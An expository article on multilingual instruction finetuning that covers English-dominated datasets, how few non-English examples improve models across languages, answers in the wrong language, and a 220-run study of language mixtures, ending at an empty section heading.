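# Multilingual instruction finetuning: the effects of English-heavy training data and the datasets built to correct them

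## What instruction finetuning is and which languages its data covers

Instruction finetuning (IFT) teaches a language model to answer requests instead of merely continuing text. Developers take a model that already predicts text well and train it further on pairs of instructions and answers. Many papers call this stage supervised finetuning (SFT). People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most of the widely used datasets are mainly in English, and models tend to follow instructions less reliably outside English. Multilingual instruction finetuning tries to remedy this by adding pairs in more languages or by relying on what a model learns in English to transfer to other languages.

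### From predicting text to answering requests

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token. The resulting base model already contains most of the knowledge of the finished system, but it is awkward to use. Given a request, it may add a second request instead of answering, because requests often come in lists.

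Instruction finetuning corrects this by training the model on pairs of instructions and answers. *MURI* (Köksal, Thaler and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for deriving instructions from existing texts, gives a typical pair in Persian. The instruction asks for an explanation of Michel Foucault's concept of heterotopia, and the answer defines it as his term for spaces that are in some way "other". *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) mentions more everyday requests, such as a recipe for a given list of ingredients. After training on many pairs across many subjects, the model also answers requests that were not in its training data.

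The training objective is short. Write x for the instruction, y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the answer, and θ for the model's weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. In words, this is the negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training presses hardest where the model found the right answer least likely.

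Pretraining applies the same formula to every token of a text, but in finetuning many developers leave out the instruction's tokens. Indurthi, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multilingual Instruction Finetuning via Linguistically Natural and Diverse Datasets*, compute the loss only on the output tokens, and so do Maheshwary, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *M2Lingual*, a fully synthetic dataset in 70 languages. The model therefore learns to write the language of the answers but only has to read the language of the instructions. Clumsy Persian is tolerable in an instruction, but in an answer it teaches the model to write clumsy Persian. Indurthi and colleagues rely on this difference when they pair machine-translated instructions with answers taken from native text.

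Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only small matrices, whose product it adds to those weights. *Getting More from Less* (2024), for example, used LoRA to finetune models on 10,000 translation examples per language pair.

### What "alignment" means

"Alignment" has several meanings in this literature. Maheshwary and colleagues use "aligning" a model to mean getting it to follow instructions. In safety research, the word usually refers to safe conduct, such as refusing to help with a fraud. Indurthi and colleagues reserve "alignment tuning" for an optional stage after instruction finetuning. *MEXA* (2024), a method for evaluating English-centred models in other languages, concerns "cross-lingual alignment", which is how similar a model's internal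 representations of a sentence and its translation are.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. It might represent an English request and its Persian translation almost identically but refuse only the English one, or it might follow instructions well in both languages, including harmful ones. For a person using the model, alignment includes both following instructions and behaving safely, so an aligned model does what the user asks, in the user's language, within the limits the developer set.

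Similar internal representations also offer a mechanism for cross-lingual transfer, which is improvement in one language caused by training in another. Köksal and colleagues cite mBERT, an early multilingual model, as evidence that training on many languages can place them in a single space of meanings. If a Persian question lands near its English translation in that space, a habit the model learned from English answers has a fair chance of applying to the Persian question as well. The alternative to relying on transfer is to put Persian pairs into the training set.

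### Where the pairs come from

People can write instructions and answers from scratch, which produces natural language but is expensive, and speakers of many languages are hard to find. Developers can log conversations between users and existing chatbots, which is cheap but raises privacy problems and collects a lot of toxic or trivial material. Templates turn an existing labelled dataset, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, into instructions by wrapping every item in the same wording. Indurthi and colleagues found one Telugu template repeated several thousand times. Machine translation can convert English pairs into other languages, but it introduces errors and "translationese", the simplified and unidiomatic style of translated text. Finally, a language model can generate new pairs, often from existing examples, if it works well in that language.

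The choice of method largely determines which languages end up in a dataset. Researchers usually describe this with resource levels: a high-resource language has much digital text and labelled data, and a low-resource language has little. They draw the line in different places. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, use a scale from 0 to 5 that reflects how much text and catalogued data a language has. They treat levels 4 and 5 as higher-resourced (24 of their 101 languages, from English to Hindi and Turkish), level 3 as mid-resourced (Afrikaans, Indonesian), and the rest, a little over half, as lower-resourced (Hausa, Gujarati, Sinhala). Indurthi and colleagues put Hindi in the middle group. Maheshwary and colleagues use only two levels, which they take from NLLB, a translation project covering 200 languages, and they count any language missing from its list as low-resource.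 Their comparison of six multilingual datasets looks like this:

| Dataset | How its makers got the data | Size | Languages | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Human writing | 10,000 conversations | 35 | 32 | 3 |
| Aya Dataset | Human writing | 200,000 pairs | 70 | 32 | 38 |
| MultiAlpaca | Machine generation and translation | 52,000 pairs | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Bactrian-X | Translated instructions, machine-generated answers | 3.4 million pairs | 52 | 36 | 16 |
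| ShareGPT | Logged chats | 94,000 conversations | 45 | 39 | 6 |
| WildChat | Logged chats | 1.04 million conversations | 74 | 50 | 24 |

The Aya Dataset, which volunteers wrote in their own languages, is the only dataset in the table in which low-resource languages outnumber the others. WildChat covers the most languages, but two thirds of them are high-resource.

Sources disagree on these language counts. *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an audit by Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), lists 20 languages for OpenAssistant and one for ShareGPT, while Maheshwary and colleagues list 35 and 45, respectively. The creators of the Aya Dataset count 65 languages in it, not 70. Some of these differences probably come from different releases of the same data, and some may come from different rules about how much text a language needs to be counted.

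A list of languages also doesn't show how many examples each language has. Singh and colleagues report that English makes up 90% of the instruction data Meta used for its Llama 2 models, although that data covers 27 languages. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated pairs, and P3, a set of 12 million examples from templates, are entirely in English. Among datasets with multilingual aims, the English share is 45% for Okapi, 39% for xP3, and 2% for both Bactrian-X and the Aya Dataset. Oddly, Flan 2022 is listed with 60 languages and 100% English. Üstün and colleagues note that Flan's instructions are in English even where its data is multilingual. This may explain the 100% figure, but they note the same about xP3, which is listed at 39%.

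In the sources that Üstün and colleagues combined to train their model, the share of higher-resourced languages depends strongly on how the data was made. These languages make up 97.5% of a selection of 161 existing datasets with permissive licences and 85.3% of a collection that speakers of many languages built from templates, but only 29.1% of the examples that volunteers wrote by hand and 27.3% of the machine-translated data. The machine-translated share is low because a translation system can produce equal amounts of every language it supports, though the translations may not be good enough to learn from.

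### What the figure of 73% counts

Papers in this literature repeatedly report that 73% of popular instruction datasets are mainly in English. Üstün and colleagues described them as "primarily English" in February 2024. Later, Köksal and colleagues wrote that English dominates 73% of the most popular datasets, and Indurthi and colleagues made the stronger claim that 73% of prevalent instruction datasets "primarily cater to English alone". All three papers cite the same source under the name of Shayne Longpre, who led the implementation of the audit by Mahari and colleagues.

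The text of the audit does not say this. It does give the number 73%, but as the share of dataset licences that require attribution. The English figure is still plausible. It most likely comes from a chart of datasets by language family, in which English has its own category. Üstün and colleagues' paper also shares three authors with the audit, including Longpre, so it may draw on the audit's underlying records as well.

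Üstün and colleagues describe the 73% figure as a share of datasets. Each dataset counts once, whatever its size, so the figure does not mean that 73% of all instruction examples or words are English. The audit covers 44 collections divided into 1,858 datasets, and five of the collections supply 1,711 of these, or 92%. One of the five, xP3x, consists of 467 datasets with some 886 million examples, while LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, counts as five datasets. The percentage therefore depends on how the makers of a few large collections divided their material.

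The skew does not depend on that choice. In the audit's table of collections, 19 of 38 rows list a single language and only six list more than two. One of those six, CommitPackFT, is a collection of code changes, so most of its 278 "languages" are programming languages.

Mahari and colleagues also scored each country by how well the datasets serve its population:

Sₖ = Σₗ (pₖₗ × Σᵢ wₗᵢ)

Here pₖₗ is the percentage of people in country k who speak language l, and wₗᵢ is 1 if dataset i contains that language and 0 otherwise. English-speaking and Western European countries score highest, while coverage of Asia, Africa and South America is sparse. The score overstates coverage of small languages, because a dataset with a single line of Hausa raises it as much as one written entirely in Hausa. The auditors add that even when a Global South country appears to be covered, the text usually comes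 from North American or European creators and websites.

A later survey, *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), covers 103 instruction datasets and finds that English and Chinese are the most common languages. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American and British English in 21 public datasets for post-training (all training after pretraining, including instruction finetuning), which contain 11.6 million samples. It finds that 76% of the words with distinct American and British forms are in the American form, and that American forms are more common in all 21 datasets.

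*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) proposes a better unit than the dataset, the "language slice", which is one language within one dataset. A dataset in Hausa and Swahili gets two entries, which can receive different verdicts. This is useful because a project may advertise careful work by native speakers and still contain a language that its makers added later by machine translation and had one person check. A percentage of whole datasets would hide that difference.

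### Users and pretraining text

Training on logged chats may not correct the skew toward English, even though people all over the world use chatbots. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines a sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chats from a public site where visitors try out and compare models. English accounts for 458 of them, or 76.3%, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounts for 11 conversations, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian for one each, although the last three together represent roughly 14% of internet users. The site's visitors are typical of the people whose chats become public training data, though not of AI users in general.

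The imbalance is also present before finetuning. Developers rarely publish the language breakdown of their pretraining text, but Meta did for Llama 2. *MEXA* reproduces the list, in which English makes up 89.70% and Ukrainian 0.07%. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the English share was above 92%. Both models are old, and current ones may have different proportions. Still, most experiments on multilingual finetuning start from open base models of this general kind, and a base model trained on little Ukrainian text starts finetuning with little ability in the language.

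### Two opposing expectations

How much the skew in finetuning data matters depends on what a model learns from finetuning. In *LIMA* (2023), which introduced the small collection of the same name, Chunting Zhou and colleagues finetuned a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples and obtained a capable assistant. Based on this result, they proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

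If the hypothesis holds across languages, finetuning on English pairs might be enough. A base model that can already read and write Persian would only have to learn that a question calls for an answer, and it could learn that in English. This argument has two weaknesses. First, finetuning that teaches only format cannot supply vocabulary missing from pretraining, so the argument covers only languages the base model already knows reasonably well. Second, replying in the user's own language is also part of the format, and English-only data never demonstrates it.

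The opposite expectation is that every language needs its own examples. Üstün and colleagues hold that training data should match the conditions in which a model will be used, and that the dominance of English clearly violates this principle. On this view, a model trained on English pairs learns to answer well in English, and any improvement in Persian is a side effect.

The two views predict different results. If finetuning teaches format, a handful of Persian examples should bring most of the available gain, and the remaining gap between languages should track the amount of pretraining text in each. If each language needs its own data, Persian scores should keep rising as Persian examples are added. Testing this requires measuring answer quality in every language. Some studies use exams with fixed answers. Others use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers.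 Its judgments are probably least reliable in the languages it handles worst.

A result from Indurthi and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the causes. They finetuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, on similar amounts of generated data in four languages, including about 524,000 pairs in Telugu, 570,000 in Hindi and 558,000 in Spanish. They tested it on a machine-translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and it scored 36.3% in Telugu, 44.7% in Hindi and 45.6% in Spanish. The lower Telugu score could be due to thin pretraining in Telugu or a bad translation of the exam. To isolate the effect of the finetuning data, an experimenter has to keep the base model, the test and the total number of examples fixed, and change only the languages of the examples.

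## How far a few non-English examples go: the fixed-size experiments

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups took a fixed number of English examples and replaced some of them with examples in other languages. The models they used are now old, and one of those models' worst failures has largely disappeared from newer ones. Later papers still cite the main finding that a few dozen non-English examples can improve a model in many languages, including some that the examples don't cover.

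### Forty examples among several thousand

The best-known result comes from Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They used PaLM 2-S, a smaller model in a family that Google had pretrained on text in hundreds of languages. They trained it on instruction-response pairs, 1,000 from LIMA and 3,640 from OpenAssistant. The pairs were in English, and they used Google Translate to translate them into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, so every pair existed in 12 languages. The test set was 617 other instructions, translated the same way.

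The main experiment divided a certain percentage of the training set evenly among all 12 languages and left the rest in English. Each question appeared once, in one language. The percentage ranged from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, with one extra mix at 1%. The 1% mix contained only 40 non-English examples, three or four for each of the 11 other languages, but it produced most of the improvement outside English. English scores fell as examples in other languages replaced more of the English ones.

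At 100%, each language had a twelfth of the examples. The resulting mixed model matched or beat the single-language models in 8 of the 12 languages, although each single-language model had trained on 12 times as many examples in its own language. Both kinds of model trained on the same questions and answers, but most of the mixed model's were in other languages. The result suggests that training on an example in Finnish could improve PaLM 2's answers in Hebrew.

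The 1% mix also brought a quick improvement in languages that were absent from finetuning. Shaham and colleagues found this when they repeated the experiment with English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili in the training mix and tested the models on the six remaining languages as well. They then started with a single language and added others one at a time, up to six, always dividing the same number of examples evenly among them. The average score in the six unseen languages rose until the mix had three or four languages and then levelled off.

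It is less clear which languages make the best additions. Of the models tuned on one language, the English one did best on average across the others, and the Italian and Spanish ones also scored consistently well. The Hindi one did worst, but still scored over 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. A test with seven Slavic languages didn't show that related languages help each other most. Croatian and Czech data helped in Russian more than Serbian data did, even though Serbian shares the Cyrillic script with Russian. The amount of pretraining text in a language correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well finetuning in it transferred to others.

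### What a score of 50% means

All these scores come from side-by-side comparisons. To score a model in Hebrew, Shaham and colleagues compared its answers with those of a model tuned on the full training set in Hebrew only. The judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, saw each pair of answers twice, in both orders. An answer won if the judge picked it both times, and the pair counted as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. With W wins and T ties over N instructions,

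score = 100 × (W + T/2) / N

Suppose the model with 40 non-English examples answers 100 Hebrew instructions, winning 35 comparisons, tying 20 and losing 45. A tie counts as half a win, so its score is (35 + 10) / 100 = 45%. Quite different results can produce the same score. A model can score 30% by winning 30 comparisons and losing 70, or by winning none, tying 60 and losing 40.

A score of 50% means that a model does as well as one tuned in the same language. If PaLM 2 wrote poor Swahili whatever its finetuning data, both models would be poor and the score would still be 50%. The experiment can therefore show that 40 examples do nearly as much for Swahili as several thousand Swahili ones, but not that Swahili speakers get answers as good as English speakers do.

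Shaham and colleagues had native speakers grade some of the single-language models' answers to 50 instructions in each of English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. The grades were similar to or better than those reported for LIMA in English, so these models were a reasonably strong baseline in those four languages. Nobody ran the same check for Swahili, Estonian or Hindi. In the four languages checked, the judge agreed with people 75% to 79.5% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 79% to 85% of the time, so its judgments there are usable but somewhat noisy.

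### Answering in the wrong language

Unlike PaLM 2, many models of this period understood a question in one language but answered it in another, usually English. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks in Chinese for help planning a wedding, and a model that replies in fluent English that it would be happy to help. GPT-3.5, the judge, gave this reply 3 out of 3, even though its instructions required the answer to be in the language of the question. Chen and colleagues therefore used a separate program to identify the language of every answer, and gave a score of zero to answers in the wrong language.

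Shaham and colleagues checked for the same problem by hand. They sampled 20 answers for each of the 12 languages, all from models tuned on a single other language, and found that 239 of the 240 were in the language of the prompt. They attribute this to PaLM 2's pretraining, which was multilingual by design, whereas the LLaMA models in most other studies had pretraining centred on English.

A later study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025), makes this explanation plausible. It examined which tokens ranked highest at each of Llama 3 8B's layers, the successive stages of computation that produce a token. English tokens dominated in the early and middle layers, even when the prompt was in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. In the last few layers, tokens of the right language overtook the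 English ones when the model went on to answer in that language, but English stayed ahead when it answered in the wrong one.

Changing a single token can be enough to keep an answer in the right language. Across 15 languages, Llama 3 8B wrote 36.5% of its answers entirely in the right language. Nie and colleagues found the first token in the wrong language in each faulty answer, replaced it with the token that a multilingually finetuned version of the model would have produced, and let the original model continue. This raised the share to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingually finetuned version. A model with more multilingual pretraining presumably makes the late switch more reliably, although Nie and colleagues did not examine PaLM 2.

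Answering in the wrong language has since become much rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how often finished models answered entirely in the right language. When the prompt and the expected answer were in the same language, Llama 2 70B did so 48.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 46.0%, but Llama 3.1 70B reached 99.0% and GPT-4o 98.9%. The rates were lower when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, at 81.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and 92.4% for GPT-4o. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) looked at a smaller error, stray Latin letters in text that should have had none, and found it in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from the open model Qwen3-235B.

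### The same experiment on English-centred models

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, ran a fixed-size experiment on models that did have this problem. They used Llama 2 7B and 70B, Falcon 7B and, in a 2024 revision, Llama 3 8B. The training set began as 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant. They replaced 200 of these with Spanish conversations, then another 200 with Russian ones, and did the same for German, Chinese and French, until 31% of the set was non-English. They tested the models in up to 19 languages on five tasks.

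In the chat task, GPT-3.5 graded answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Adding Spanish alone raised scores sharply in most of the other languages, and with Llama 2 7B the scores levelled off once the mix had three languages. Scores were about as high in languages missing from the mix as in those included. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores mostly levelled off at two languages, and its scores outside English often matched its English ones. Kew and colleagues concluded that two to three finetuning languages are "necessary and sufficient" for a model to generalise to others.

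This holds only for languages that the base model already knows, though a surprisingly small amount of pretraining text is enough. German counts as high-resource in these experiments with 0.17% of Llama 2's pretraining text, or about 3.4 billion tokens, and Bulgarian counts as medium-resource with 0.02%. Greek, Hindi and Icelandic don't appear in Meta's published breakdown, and Llama 2 7B stayed poor in them whatever the mix of finetuning data. Its answers were in the right language and looked convincing at first, but were mostly nonsense. Llama 3 8B, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, did better in Greek and Hindi with the same finetuning data, but remained weak in Icelandic.

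The effect also depended heavily on the task:

| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect of adding languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Free text in the user's language | Large gain |
| Sentence simplification | A simpler sentence in the same language | Large gain |
| Finding an answer in a passage | A phrase copied from the passage | Small gain |
| Commonsense questions | A letter from A to E | No consistent gain |
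| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Nothing; the testers compare the probabilities of fixed answers | No gain |

The gains are large on tasks where the model has to choose which language to write in, but vanish on other tasks. This suggests that the extra languages mostly taught the models to reply in the language of the question. Kew and colleagues also gave any answer in the wrong language the lowest grade, so part of the increase in helpfulness comes from more answers being in the right language. They see their result as a refinement of the superficial alignment hypothesis. In their view, a little multilingual data teaches the model to match its output language to the input, and the model then draws on what it learned in pretraining.

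But answering in the right language more often can't fully explain the gains for PaLM 2. Its single-language models already did so almost every time, and 40 examples still improved their answers. Shaham and colleagues do not identify what else the models learned from those examples.

Swapping in a new language also increases the total share of non-English examples and brings in new questions, since the Spanish conversations in OpenAssistant are not translations of the English ones. Kew and colleagues tested whether either change explained the gains. With the number of non-English examples fixed at 400, scores rose with each additional language, whereas adding examples without adding languages helped less. The gains were about the same when they used machine translations of the original English conversations instead of new ones. So the gains seem to have come from the variety of languages.

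### Whether a second language is necessary

The claim that a few languages are enough has held up better than the claim that they are necessary. Even in the original study, Falcon 7B did well in French after finetuning on English alone.

In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) tested English-only finetuning more thoroughly. They tuned Llama 2 13B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written English examples, and had fluent speakers grade its answers in French, Portuguese and Russian from 0 to 2. The model scored 1.87 for answering in the right language. When tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples instead, it scored 1.27 and often produced incoherent text, although its English was nearly as good. The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate ten times too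 high made the model mix languages, and a rate ten times too low made its answers in some languages miss the point of the task.

Kew and colleagues used 3,200 conversations, which is between these two sizes. Their result probably applies to small English datasets, where a model easily learns to always write in English, and may not apply to larger datasets when the learning rate is carefully chosen.

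A model could answer in the right language and still give a worse answer than it did in English. The Llama model tuned on Dolly scored 1.77 for helpfulness in English and 1.35 in the other three languages, and 1.80 against 1.46 for factual accuracy. It could explain the rules of sports popular in the United States when asked in English, but often made them up in other languages. None of the changes that Chirkova and Nikoulina tried, including adding translated examples and starting from a more multilingual base model, improved factual accuracy outside English. This fits the view that finetuning teaches a model how to answer but adds little knowledge. The PaLM 2 scores could not have revealed this gap because they include no comparisons between languages.

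### Equal compute and multilingual base models

Chen and colleagues worked with a larger dataset and asked whether a developer with a fixed compute budget should train one model per language or one model for all of them. They machine-translated the 52,000 examples of Alpaca into eight languages and compared four options. The first two, training a separate model on each language and training one model on all the data together, take the same total compute. The other two form a fixed-size experiment in the strict sense, with one model trained on English alone and the other on a random mix of all nine languages cut down to the same size. Each of these takes only as much compute as one of the separate models.

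They tested the models on 50 questions that native speakers had translated. English-only models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but very poorly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, with a few exceptions. Models trained on the cut-down mix performed much more evenly across languages and sometimes matched the separate models. On Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the training data, they did better than models trained on the full mix, which suggests that long training on a fixed set of languages can make a model worse at others.

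Among the options that take more compute, whether separate models or a shared one did better depended on the finetuning method. With LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only small added matrices, the separate model scored higher in only two of 30 combinations of base model and language. Both were with LLaMA, in Russian and in Chinese. The difference in Chinese was large, with 118.5 points out of 150 for the separate model and 95 for the shared one. When Chen and colleagues updated all the weights of BLOOM, a multilingual open model, the separate models were generally better at the largest size, 7 billion parameters. They trained each model only once, so small differences may be noise.

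Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, studied two base models with more multilingual pretraining. The first was a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on the 24 official EU languages, with English making up about 44% of the text. The second was Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model from Mistral. They finetuned both in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, using translations of LIMA and parts of the much larger Bactrian-X.

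Their abstract reports gains of up to 9.9% from multilingual data, but that figure compares a model tuned on Italian alone with one tuned on the full data in all five languages, which is five times as much data. When the total was fixed, each question appeared in only one of the five languages, and the results for the smaller model were inconsistent. An even mix of all five languages beat single-language training with 1,030 examples but lost to it with about 64,000. An even mix without English lost in every case. Mixtral, however, improved with mixed data in nearly all comparisons.

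Weber and colleagues also found that the smaller model kept improving with more finetuning data, which they take as a counterexample to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Mixtral, by contrast, did well with only 1,030 examples. A few examples may be enough only when the base model is strong, which would also explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed fewer languages than the small one. However, their evidence depends on GPT-4's judgments. In a check on German answers, GPT-4 agreed with people only 39% of the time, while people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

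Even if three or four languages are enough, using many more might do harm. Soykan and Şahin (2024), in *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, divided 67,000 Bactrian-X examples among one to 52 languages. The performance of BLOOM 7B peaked at 13 to 14 languages and then declined, and no way of choosing the languages was best for every model and test. But the differences were tiny. BLOOM averaged 56.1% without finetuning and 56.7% with the best selection of 14 languages. All five tests were multiple-choice, the kind of task in which Kew and colleagues had found almost no effect, so the results provide little evidence about conversation.

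### Limits of the evidence

Much of this work depends on machine translation. In the PaLM 2 study, translation produced both the non-English training data and the test, and translated tests have flaws of their own. Translation also weakened the single-language models used as baselines. A model tuned only on Hebrew learned from several thousand translated answers, including any errors and stiff phrasing Google Translate had added, while the mixed models also learned from original English answers. Such a baseline is easier to match than a model tuned on several thousand answers written by Hebrew speakers, and nobody in these studies trained such a model.

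The fixed total also makes the results harder to interpret, because every added Hebrew example replaces an English one, and English was the most useful single language in Shaham and colleagues' own comparison. When scores level off after the first 40 examples, further Hebrew examples could be adding nothing, or they could be helping while the loss of English examples cancels the benefit. Likewise, the fall in English scores could come from interference between languages or from having less English data. At 1% neither problem matters much, because the English part of the set barely shrinks, so the finding about 40 examples is safer than the finding that more examples bring little. In practice developers have no reason to discard English data. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), for example, keep all of it and add other languages in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*.

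Most of these experiments tested short, everyday requests. They did not cover refusing harmful requests, and they stopped after instruction finetuning. Developers now often continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) points out that neither Shaham and colleagues nor Kew and colleagues examined whether the effect of so little multilingual data survives that stage. (It also confuses the two papers. The 40 examples come from the PaLM 2 study, and the phrase "necessary and sufficient" comes from the study of English-centred models.) A model that learned to answer in Hebrew from three or four examples could easily stop doing so if later training rewards correct answers regardless of the language in which it reasons.

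## Adding languages on top of English: the 220-run study and related work

Developers who want a model to work in more languages usually keep all their English examples and add examples in other languages. Several studies have tested this, and most found that English scores held steady or rose as languages were added. Scores in other languages also improved, especially in those included in the training data. Unlike the fixed-size experiments, this design removes no English examples, but each added language makes the training set larger and the training longer.

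### What parallel translations hold constant

Suppose a developer has 10,000 English arithmetic problems with worked solutions. Adding 10,000 unrelated Spanish problems would add both a new language and new mathematical content, so either could explain a gain. If the Spanish problems are translations of the English ones, only the language is new. Since all the English problems are still there, a fall in English scores can't come from a lack of English data and would suggest interference between the languages.

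The total amount of training data still doubles. The model trains on every problem twice, in different words, and gets twice as many weight updates from each pass through the data. To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, an experimenter could add English paraphrases of the problems to the English-only model's training data, or at least train that model for the same number of updates.

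### The 220 runs

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, finetuned five base models on 22 language mixtures for each of two tasks, for a total of 220 runs. The models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. The mixtures had one to ten languages, with the same number of examples from each language in a mixture. The tests were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which was not in the training data. French, German, Russian, Chinese and Thai were used only for training.

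For arithmetic, the models were trained on 10,000 problems per language with step-by-step solutions and tested on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems that people translated from English. In the other task, API calling, the model reads a dialogue and writes a command for an outside program, such as a calculator. Dhaliwal and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate an English API-calling dataset, producing 3,174 training queries and 399 test queries per language. A command counts as correct only if its name, argument names and argument values all match the expected command exactly.

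The simplest comparison is between training on English alone and training on English plus one other language:

| Test language | Median gain, API calling | Median gain, arithmetic | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 points | 8.4 points | 87.5% | 73.9 to 94.5 |
| Another non-English language | 3.38 points | 1.6 points | 74.4% | 67.1 to 80.5 |
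| English | 0.88 points | 3.4 points | 75.0% | 59.8 to 85.8 |

Adding Swahili, for example, usually helped most in Swahili, but it also tended to help in Bengali and even in English. The gains outside the added language are small. On a test of 250 problems, a gain of 1.6 points is four problems, which is well within the noise of a single run. The evidence for these gains is how often the bilingual models won. In English, they won 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four added languages, five models and two tasks.

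The intervals are probably too narrow, though, because they treat the comparisons as independent. Each combination of model and task has only one English-only run, and all the bilingual models for that combination are compared with it. If that run happened to turn out badly, all of those bilingual models would look better.

Training length is a bigger worry. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained each model for up to six passes through its data, which they considered enough for every mixture to converge, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. With 512 examples per weight update, six passes through the API-calling data come to about 35 updates for English alone, 70 for two languages and 350 for ten. Keeping the best version guards against overtraining, but it doesn't help a model that needed more updates. Some of the gain from a second language could therefore come from the extra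 updates. They list comparisons with a fixed amount of text as future work.

This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the table's first two rows, because all the bilingual models for a task had the same amount of data. Adding a language improved results in that language by roughly six or seven points more than adding a different one did. In API calling, part of that advantage may come from learning the conventions of the translated data, which keeps command and argument names in English but translates some of the argument values. A model trained only in English has no way to learn which values to translate.

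### Coverage and direct inclusion in one equation

To summarise all the runs, Dhaliwal and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a model's accuracy on one task in one language from a few facts about the model and its training. With L for the number of training languages, it reads:

accuracy = constant + 0.302 × log₁₀(model size) + 0.265 (if Qwen) − 0.207 (if arithmetic) − 0.110 (if not finetuned) + 0.089 (if the test language is in the training set) + 0.053 × √(L/10)

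The regression was fitted to 70% of the results and explained 80.5% of the variation in the rest. Assuming accuracy is measured from 0 to 1, having the test language in the training set is associated with an extra 8.9 percentage points. Going from one training language to ten raises the coverage term, √(L/10), from 0.32 to 1, which adds about 3.6 points, while going from one to two adds only 0.7. A tenfold increase in model size adds about 30 points, far more than either language factor.

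The 95% intervals are 0.074 to 0.104 for direct inclusion and 0.018 to 0.089 for coverage, so both exclude zero. Dhaliwal and colleagues conclude that variety helps even when the test language is missing from the training data. But since each language adds the same number of examples, L also measures the total amount of data, and no regression on these runs can separate the two effects. The better evidence for variety itself still comes from Kew and colleagues, who held the number of non-English examples constant and got higher scores with more languages.

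### Doing without the language itself

Training on other languages can sometimes substitute for training on the target language. Using the largest model in each family, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared training on English and the target language, such as Japanese, with training on four, six or nine languages that did not include the target.

For Spanish and Japanese, the mixtures without the target language matched or significantly beat the bilingual one in 87.5% of cases with four languages and in every case with six or nine. For Bengali and Swahili, even mixtures of nine other languages statistically matched the bilingual one in only 62.5% of cases and never beat it. These percentages each appear to be based on eight cases (two languages, two models and two tasks), so 62.5% is five out of eight.

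Models finetuned without English also matched the bilingual models on English tests in every comparison when finetuned on six or nine languages, and in three quarters of comparisons when finetuned on four. But in arithmetic, where one might expect a model to depend most on English, half of the four-language comparisons favoured including English.

The mixtures without the language had much more data, since nine languages supply four and a half times as much as two. Results described as "statistically level" may also differ by several points, because a test with a few hundred questions can miss a gap of that size. Still, a developer who already has data in nine languages probably has little to gain from adding Spanish. The same developer should look for Swahili examples, however, as Dhaliwal and colleagues also recommend.

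### How many examples each language needs

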